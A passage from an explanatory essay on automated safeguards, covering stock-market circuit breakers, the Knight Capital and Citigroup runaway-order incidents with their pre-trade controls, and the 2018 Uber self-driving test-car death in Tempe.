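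Meanwhile, there were 1,278 single-share pauses, according to the official count given in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, while the other 80 per cent of such products had none.

Exchange-traded products were vulnerable because traders price them from the value of the products' holdings. Suppose a fund held equal amounts of ten shares and was worth $100 on Friday. Six of the shares are trading, each down 10 per cent, and contribute $54. The other four are paused or have not opened. They are worth $40 if their prices have not changed and $32 if they have fallen by 20 per cent, so the fund could be worth anything from $86 to $94. A trader who normally bids a cent or two below the fund's value might now bid $86 or not bid at all, and then a single seller can push the fund's price out of its own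 band. Any traders who use the fund to price or hedge something else then lose a reliable price as well.

Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in a speech reported in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that orderly trading in a fund needs a smoothly functioning market for its holdings. The limit up/limit down price bands can also delay a recovery. If a fund has traded far too low, its reference price is also too low, so a quick return to a sensible price can breach the upper limit and trigger another pause.

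The pauses probably added a shortage of prices to the existing shortage of buyers, which kept some buyers away for longer. They were not to blame for all of the disruption, because order books were thin before the first pause, and prices have to move violently to trigger one. Late openings don't explain everything either. A popular fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had extreme price swings that morning, although the shares listed on Nasdaq had all opened on time.

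### Four halts in ten days

The market-wide halt finally triggered in March 2020, as investors took in the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. It triggered four times that month, always at the threshold of a 7 per cent fall from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
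| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanics of the halts worked well. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time, and every S&P 500 share had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The weakest part was the coordination between the share and futures markets. CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, did not receive the automatic message, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each breach. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

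The futures market's own safeguard had also deprived share traders of information. CME did not let the E-mini fall more than 5 per cent overnight, and it reached that limit before three of the four halts. Share traders could then see that the market would open at least 5 per cent down, but not whether it was heading for a 7 per cent fall. CME has since widened the limit to 7 per cent. It also now reopens its futures five minutes before shares reopen, so that share traders have a futures price to guide them.

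It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to have done so without causing harm, because prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are normally most erratic, and prices would probably have settled somewhat by 10 o'clock anyway. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a World Federation of Exchanges study of the same four days, found that after the halts returns stabilised on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, according to DerivSource. Both studies came from bodies whose members run the halts. Neither could compare these days with similar days without a halt, because under the current rules a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. always triggers one. The index had fallen that far on only 12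 earlier days since 1962, in markets that worked differently.

The halts didn't stop prices from falling, since the index went below the 7 per cent level after every one of them. That is a weak criticism, because shares were worth less once people learned that much of the economy was about to close. A halt would have worked if it gave buyers and sellers time to find the new price in an orderly way.

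Some exchanges put a collar on the price in the auction that reopens trading after a halt. If the waiting orders would produce a price too far from the last one, the auction runs longer so that more orders can arrive. Exchange-traded products whose auctions had this feature were less likely to need another pause in the following half hour than those without it. Different exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the gap, but the result fits the earlier evidence from the E-mini that pauses help largely because they give orders time to collect. Nasdaq did not have the feature in March 2020 but has since added it.

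### Selling before the door closes

An old worry about trading halts is that they can cause the price falls they are meant to interrupt. If a price is close to the threshold that triggers a halt, anyone who may need to sell that day has a reason to sell before trading stops. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives others the same reason to sell quickly. This is another amplifying feedback loop, which economists call the magnet effect.

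In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The authorities withdrew the rule the next day.

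The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, and the second halt stopped trading until the next day. Shareholders who wanted to sell after the first halt therefore had a strong reason to do so immediately. New York had made much the same mistake in 1997, when less than 3 percentage points separated the first halt from the second, and the American industry later thought this might have added to the selling. The current American thresholds leave 6 points between the first two halts, and the second, like the first, lasts only 15 minutes.

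*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, gives the worry a formal basis with a model in which no one panics. Investors differ in how highly they value shares, so the more optimistic ones borrow from the others to hold more. For example, an investor might hold $200 of shares, half of it bought with borrowed money. While the market is open, she can sell shares as prices fall to protect what she has left. While it is closed she can't, and if bad news arrives she could lose everything and still owe money.

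She therefore wants to sell shares and repay her loan before the halt. The likely buyers are people who already thought less of the shares than she did, so the price has to drop to attract them. Her sale becomes more urgent as the price gets closer to the threshold. In the model, volatility, trading and the chance of reaching the threshold all increase as the price approaches it. The four economists also found support for these predictions in market data.

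In their model, a halt makes people worse off if they were trading mainly to share risk, because it prevents useful trades, but it can make them better off if they were mostly speculating on mistaken beliefs.

Measuring the magnet effect is difficult because a market that has just fallen 6 per cent is turbulent whether or not there is a threshold at 7 per cent. Evidence from limits on single shares is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan, where shares could not trade beyond a daily price limit, sped up as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence of this at the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction. The difference makes sense if people fear being unable to sell, since a short auction hardly delays them.

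In the United States, an advisory subcommittee cited the Chinese experience in 2016 and recommended moving the first threshold back to 10 per cent. The MWCB Working Group rejected that change after March 2020, arguing that it saw no sign of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and rebounded before reaching 7. On the halt days it fell past 7 per cent and stopped falling at various levels short of 13.

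This evidence is thin. The index fell at least 6 per cent on five days that month and reached 7 per cent on four of them, which is compatible with a strong magnet effect or none. On 16 March it reached the threshold one second after the opening, so traders had no time to rush to sell before the halt. Only the fall on 18 March was slow enough for them to see that the index was nearing the threshold. The group had good reason to think that the American halts were not repeating the Chinese failure, because the market reopened four times and never went straight to the next threshold. It is still unclear whether the 7 per cent threshold attracts some extra selling as the index falls towards it. The effect of the 20 per cent threshold, which closes the market for the day, is also unknown, and the index has not yet reached it.

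### Ten halts in Seoul

South Korea has more recent experience of market-wide halts than any other country. The chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix dominate its main index, the KOSPI, which in 2026 came to depend on investors' expectations for artificial intelligence. The halt on 26 June was the fifth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Three more followed in July and a ninth on 15 October. The tenth came on 6 November, three minutes after the opening, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The United States had six market-wide halts between 1988 and early 2021, counting the two on 27 October 1997.

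Korea's first threshold is a fall of 8 per cent in the KOSPI that lasts for a minute. Trading then halts for 20 minutes, during which traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows (UA.News, *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%*, 2026). The next thresholds are 15 and 20 per cent, and the last ends trading for the day. The exchange also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which stops only program trading, for five minutes, when index futures fall 5 per cent for at least a minute. It used the sidecar again on 4 December, when the KOSPI was down about 4.5 per cent (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

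The reported reasons for the falls that triggered the year's ten halts included doubts about spending on AI, American economic data, fighting between the United States and Iran, and the result of the American midterm elections. None was a software fault or a mistyped order. This suggests that the halts were not failing or making matters worse, despite their number. By 23 November the KOSPI was 48 per cent below its June peak, according to IBTimes Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). A 20-minute pause could not have prevented that fall, and a halt rule should not try to.

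Still, ten halts in one year give investors plenty of practice at anticipating the next one, and the magnet effect depends on that anticipation. On 15 October the KOSPI closed down 7.57 per cent, slightly above the 8 per cent trigger level, so on that day at least the halt did not lead to another rush of selling. A proper test of the magnet effect would compare the speed of trading when the index has fallen just short of 8 per cent with the speed at similar falls in years when nobody expected a halt.

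### Eleven shares of SK Hynix

Most large Korean shares also trade on Nextrade, a newer competing venue that opens before the main exchange, at 8:00 a.m. The main exchange sets its first price of the day in an auction, but Nextrade began the day with continuous trading, so the first matched buyer and seller could set the price.

On 28 July 2026 shares in SK Hynix, one of South Korea's largest companies, briefly fell 30 per cent, the most that Korean rules allow in a day, in Nextrade's early session. They did so again on 6 August, when traders exchanged 11 shares at 1,168,000 won each, for a total of less than $10,000. By the end of that 50-minute session the share price was down only about 2 per cent.

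The first collapse did real damage elsewhere, on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that offers a contract whose price follows SK Hynix shares. 張 reports in *SK海力士再於另類交易平台股價大波動 盤前曾瀉3成 十日內第2次* that the contract fell about 20 per cent on 28 July and that, within two minutes, forced sales closed nearly $60 million of positions held by traders who had bet on a rise.

Forced sales, or liquidations, happen because people hold such contracts with borrowed money. A trader who puts down $1,000 to hold a $5,000 contract loses the whole deposit if the price falls 20 per cent. The exchange's software sells the contract before that, when the deposit runs low, and those sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next trader's liquidation. By the time the Korean price recovers a few minutes later, the software has already sold the positions.

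No halt in Seoul could have protected these traders. The main exchange had not opened, its circuit breaker is triggered by moves in an index rather than in a single share, and Nextrade's 30 per cent limit was wide enough to allow the damaging price. Even if Nextrade had paused at once, Hyperliquid would have kept trading on the last price it had received. A safeguard at Hyperliquid would have been more useful, such as ignoring any price based on trades in a handful of shares, or waiting for a second source before selling someone's position.

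Nextrade defended its design by saying that alternative venues are for executing trades and the main exchange is responsible for setting opening and closing prices. That division of labour would be fair if nobody used Nextrade's prices for anything else. Nextrade nevertheless planned a change from 14 September, described in 金融界's *SK海力士一周内两度盘前暴跌30% 韩国另类交易所Nextrade频现“鬼影交易”遭质疑* (2026). An order priced at least 10 per cent away from the previous close would start a two-minute auction, held at the price at which the most shares could trade. Eleven shares offered at 30 per cent below the close would then have to wait two minutes for a better bid. An order 9 per cent below the close would still trade immediately, which could be enough to wipe out a trader on Hyperliquid who had borrowed more heavily.

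## Runaway orders at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Trading halts act after bad orders have reached the market and moved a price. A firm can stop its own orders before then, and American brokers have been legally required to try since 2011. This requirement covered Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, Knight's software bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

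Ten years later a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. There were several checks between the trader and the market, and some worked. The bank lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the duty six months after the flash crash. The Market Access Rule, officially Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that:

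- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- has an unreasonable price or size, either alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- looks like a duplicate;
- breaks a legal requirement that applies before an order goes in, such as a ban on that customer trading that share.

These are pre-action checks, and they cover orders typed by a person or generated by a program. The rule contains no dollar figures. SEC staff said in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that brokers should use reasonable business judgement to choose their limits and be ready to explain them.

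The broker must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control". Some customers trade through a broker's connection to the exchange and may prefer loose limits when they are in a hurry, but the broker is exposed if the trades go wrong. A broker can use an outside supplier's software if the supplier is independent of the customer, but only the broker may change the limits during the day. The broker must also review the whole system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

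### Nine years of unused code

Knight sent many of its orders through a router called SMARS, which split a customer's "parent" order into "child" orders for different exchanges. If a customer wanted to buy 500 shares, the router might send an order for 200 to one exchange and an order for 300 to another.

The router's software included an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares bought so far and stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

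In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code reused an old flag, a setting in an order that turns on a function. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight intended to delete so that the flag would activate the new code instead.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a colleague to check the work, and no one did. The staged installation probably revealed little, because orders carrying the flag did not arrive until the exchange's program started on 1 August.

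Knight had one more chance to catch the problem that morning. Starting at 8:01, some early orders for the new program triggered automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. The first went out 89 minutes before the opening, and the trading that followed lasted about half that long. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

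When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares in response to 212 small customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second. By the end it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight made more than half of all the trades in 37 of the companies, and their share prices each moved by over 10 per cent.

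### No check at the exit

A simple comparison at the point where orders left the router would have caught the fault:

shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares the customer requested

If a customer wants 500 shares, the left-hand side reaches 500 once the router has bought them all. The check would then reject any further child order because it would break the condition. The check works whatever has gone wrong inside the router, so nobody would have needed to foresee a forgotten function or a missed server.

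Another part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Nearly all of Knight's checks on orders were in the systems that fed the router. They protected against bad orders from customers but relied on the router to pass on good orders correctly. When compliance staff assessed the firm against the new rule in 2011, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One price limit carried through to child orders, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that were received before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

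An enforced limit on the size of Knight's holdings would also have helped. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The position reached about $6.65 billion. If it grew steadily, it passed the limit within a second of the opening.

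Knight's main risk monitor depended entirely on someone watching it. It gave no alarm, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the opening, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Billions of dollars in positions accumulated while people looked for the cause. This is the operator's problem that Bainbridge described.

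The SEC concluded that a second technician could have spotted the missed server and prevented the incident. That is plausible, but a colleague working from the same list can make the same mistake. Checking orders as they leave the firm seems to me the better safeguard, since it would have limited the damage from this error and from others nobody had anticipated.

### A repair that spread the fault

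Knight's technology staff tried to find the problem while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it.

Removing the new code caused more customer orders to activate the old function on those seven servers too, because the new code had kept flagged orders away from Power Peg. Undoing the release was still a sensible guess, since the system had failed on the release's first morning.

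Disconnecting the router first would have made the wrong guess harmless. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had to weigh the certain harm of cutting customers off against a loss that their own monitor showed inaccurately and late. A rule agreed beforehand could have spared them that judgement. For example, it could have required staff to disconnect whenever the account exceeded its limit and nobody could explain why within a minute. At 1,500 trades a second even that minute is expensive, so an automatic stop would have been better.

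One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. So the firm knew how to build a kill switch, but had not put one on the router that could send orders fastest and in the largest numbers. A kill switch there would have had to block new orders as well as cancel open ones, because a server running Power Peg would have replaced any orders that staff cancelled.

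### How Knight broke a rule it thought it was following

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, though some requirements took effect only that November. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had breached the rule in several ways, chiefly by having no adequate check on erroneous orders leaving the router and no firm-wide capital limit that could block an order. It fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement case under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

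Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls against the rule in 2011 and concluded that they were good enough. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, but he didn't notice the wording and believed he was certifying that the firm complied.

In its reviews, Knight also missed a warning from a few months earlier. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send unintended orders.

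A heavier fine would probably not have changed much, because the trading loss, nearly forty times the penalty, already gave Knight a strong reason to prevent such an accident. The rule was weak because it let each firm judge whether its own controls were "reasonably designed", and Knight judged wrongly. Reviewers would have been more useful if they had examined how each system could do harm instead of starting from a list of controls.

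### $58 million in the wrong box

Citigroup's error began with a trader entering an order on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader needed to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The order-entry screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

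The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which stopped an order and could not be overridden, and soft blocks, which were warnings the trader could dismiss. The basket set off both kinds, and the software put all 711 messages into a single pop-up window that displayed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

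The hard blocks still applied, and further controls acted later, in the system that carried out the trades.

| What stopped the orders | Orders stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |

That left 42 orders worth $24.6 billion free to trade. The suspensions also came too late to prevent some sales, and 283 of the 284 orders that reached the trading algorithm were partly filled. By 9:10:30, about fourteen minutes after trading began, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent below its previous close within the first five minutes.

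Citigroup sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm, largely because the algorithm, unlike Knight's router, was designed to spread sales over the day. Spreading the sales was meant to get a good price, but it also slowed the harm and left more time to intervene.

The bank's monitoring staff did not use the extra time. The desk that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and were calling other desks and reading the news to find out. A second monitoring team used a filter that removed 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the orders were cancelled.

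The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking something else, then took three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the basket. At the average pace of the sales, that delay accounts for about $350 million of shares. The FCA's summary of requirements for trading firms includes a kill function that immediately cancels all unexecuted orders. Citigroup's experience suggests that firms should time how long staff take to use that function under pressure before relying on it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants for manual actions after a fire.

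### What a warning can do

A warning works only if someone reads it, understands it and believes it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 of the 711 messages were hard blocks and the other 646 were warnings that the trader could dismiss together. The most important of these warnings, that the whole basket was over $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, did not give the basket's value.

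Traders were also used to dismissing this window. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a Citigroup trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors reported the same year that managers in the region did not monitor how often traders overrode warnings.

Both regulators criticised the design of the window, and a better design might have helped. But the trader then saw another, much shorter message, which gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion and asked for final confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK". This one case doesn't show that clear warnings are useless, but it is a good reason not to make a warning the last defence against a very large error.

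The hard blocks stopped every order that crossed their thresholds, but they checked each order separately rather than the basket as a whole. The limit was $2 billion per order, and the average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The software blocked 58 orders as impossibly large but still let through the other 291 from the same basket.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion by 2022. The same limit in London would have rejected the $444 billion basket before any shares were sold. Citigroup added the limit in London eleven days after the incident and cut the limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

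### Layers that fail together

Knight and Citigroup each had several layers of checks, but the number of layers is a poor measure of how safe the firms were. Most of Knight's checks came before the router, so they could not catch the faulty orders it generated. At Citigroup, one missing data feed disabled both the field the trader used to check the total and the warning about the basket's size. Because of this common-mode failure, the two checks offered hardly more protection than one. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's regulator, recommends a substitute source for such data, such as the previous day's closing price when the latest price is missing.

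Having several layers of checks can also tempt a firm to remove one. In January 2021 Citigroup turned off a check in its own order router because an earlier system already did the same job. A software bug caused this to turn off the router's check for duplicate orders too. Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one company's shares. The exchange raised the alarm, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it. Citigroup's own monitoring sent no alerts because they came from the check that was off.

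Nine years after Knight's failure, Citigroup, a much larger firm, had a gap in almost the same place. It had tested its controls one system at a time. Such tests can confirm that each check works, but they cannot show what happens to a bad order that passes through all of them. A better test would send deliberately absurd orders through a copy of the whole chain to see which ones the controls fail to stop.

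### When a hard limit stops a good order

The usual objection to hard limits is that they also stop legitimate orders, which can be costly when a firm urgently needs to trade. In May 2018, for example, a client was moving its shares from another bank, and Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares of one company in a closing auction. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million for a single order.

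Staff saw the rejected purchase but not the rejected sale. They split the purchase in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the auction just in time. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning. Citigroup lost $2.7 million on a trade that should have carried almost no risk.

A hard limit can turn a good order into a loss, but this one did so only because Citigroup's software didn't account for the limit and its monitoring didn't link the two orders. Citigroup later changed the software to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them. The 2022 error cost about 18 times as much as this incident, and Knight's cost 170 times as much. Two incidents are too few to show how often limits block good orders, and a firm whose limits stopped a good order every week would have a real problem. It could usually solve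 this by setting the limits well above its normal business. For example, a $4 billion limit leaves plenty of room for a $58 million basket.

For the rare large order that is genuine, someone other than the trader can approve a temporary increase in the hard limit. If traders can raise the limit themselves, it is effectively a warning that takes a few more steps to override. In the fourteen months to February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in one of their quoting systems about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required, and 31 of those changes were increases.

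Firms also have to reverse temporary increases in their limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved 5 per cent from its level when the order arrived. Staff widened this to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA recommends that firms return limits to their original values after such changes and check any automatic process that does this. If Citigroup's change had expired after a year, the 5 per cent threshold would have applied that morning, and the FCA found that the bank would then have sold less.

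## The Uber test-car death in Tempe in 2018 and the human as backup

The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a few seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, while Citigroup's trader had more than ten minutes. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself along a lit road when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

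The main account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not write regulations or determine legal fault.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and software that did all the driving on pre-mapped routes. The company told the operator, an employee in the driver's seat, to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

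### The last six seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software then kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
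| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. Unknown objects had no assigned goal, so it treated them as stationary. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered people doing so.

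No sensor had failed, but each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. She was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, and comparing a few of her positions would have shown this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. Three-tenths of a second later there was no room to do so, and it registered an emergency for the first time.

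The car had to start braking while it still had room to stop. Police tests found that it could brake on that road at 0.92 g, losing about 20 mph every second. From 44 mph it would stop in roughly 70 feet, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. That left a time budget of about 4.5 seconds from first detection to the start of braking, and the software used 4.4 of them before it recognised the danger.

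### Why Uber suppressed braking

When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it because a false alarm might make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over.

The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving cars had 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking.

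The car's behavior after that second is harder to defend. Uber limited automatic braking to 0.71 g and also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 40.

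Taken literally, these rules could almost never produce an emergency stop. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed. A second later, the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. Unless the obstacle moved away or turned out not to be there, the software would calculate that it could not prevent the collision, so it would not brake hard.

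In Tempe, suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded only when it ended. A rough calculation suggests that removing this delay alone would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low or mid thirties, because under Uber's limits braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Uber later abolished suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and let braking build up four times as fast. With those changes, the same calculation gives an impact at a little over 20 mph.

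The software did not alert the operator when suppression began, even though Uber was relying on her to act during that second. She had to spot the hazard herself and realise that the car was not going to respond. There was no time to wait and see whether the car would brake, but even an attentive operator might have done so.

### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber said this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to an early report on the crash quoted in Fortune (2018). Uber and Volvo later explained that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

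Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

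Leaving the Volvo system on would have given Uber a check that did not depend on its own software's classifications, much as a check on outgoing orders would have protected Knight from its router. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and both systems were active when Uber resumed testing nine months later. The incompatibility was a real engineering problem, but Uber could have solved it before testing at 45 mph on public roads.

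### Eyes on a phone

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

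The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure allows for a bend in the road, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. The estimate may be slightly cautious, because it seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact. A braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed, so the operator could have started full braking up to about 2.7 seconds after the bend and still stopped before impact.

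Earlier in the trip, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. One routine takeover is poor evidence of how quickly people react in an emergency, but it allows a rough estimate. At 44 mph, a car travels about 195 feet in 3 seconds and needs another 70 feet to stop. An operator who took 3 seconds to respond would therefore have needed an alert about 4.1 seconds before impact, and the actual alert came 0.2 seconds before.

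### Responsibility for the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

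Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who reviewed it caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had checked Vasquez's video before the crash.

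Arizona let companies test with a person in the car without applying for permission or meeting any conditions beyond those for ordinary traffic. Only tests with an empty car required a written statement that the vehicle met some basic conditions, such as being able to reach a safe state after a failure. Arizona therefore relied on the operator as much as Uber did. The NTSB wanted the state to make every developer submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plans. Arizona had not changed its rules by the time the findings came out in November 2019. Pennsylvania, influenced by the crash, asked for a second operator or extra training at speeds above 25 mph, though its permits were voluntary.

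Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. That conflicts with the investigators' account, but she was not watching the road in either version.

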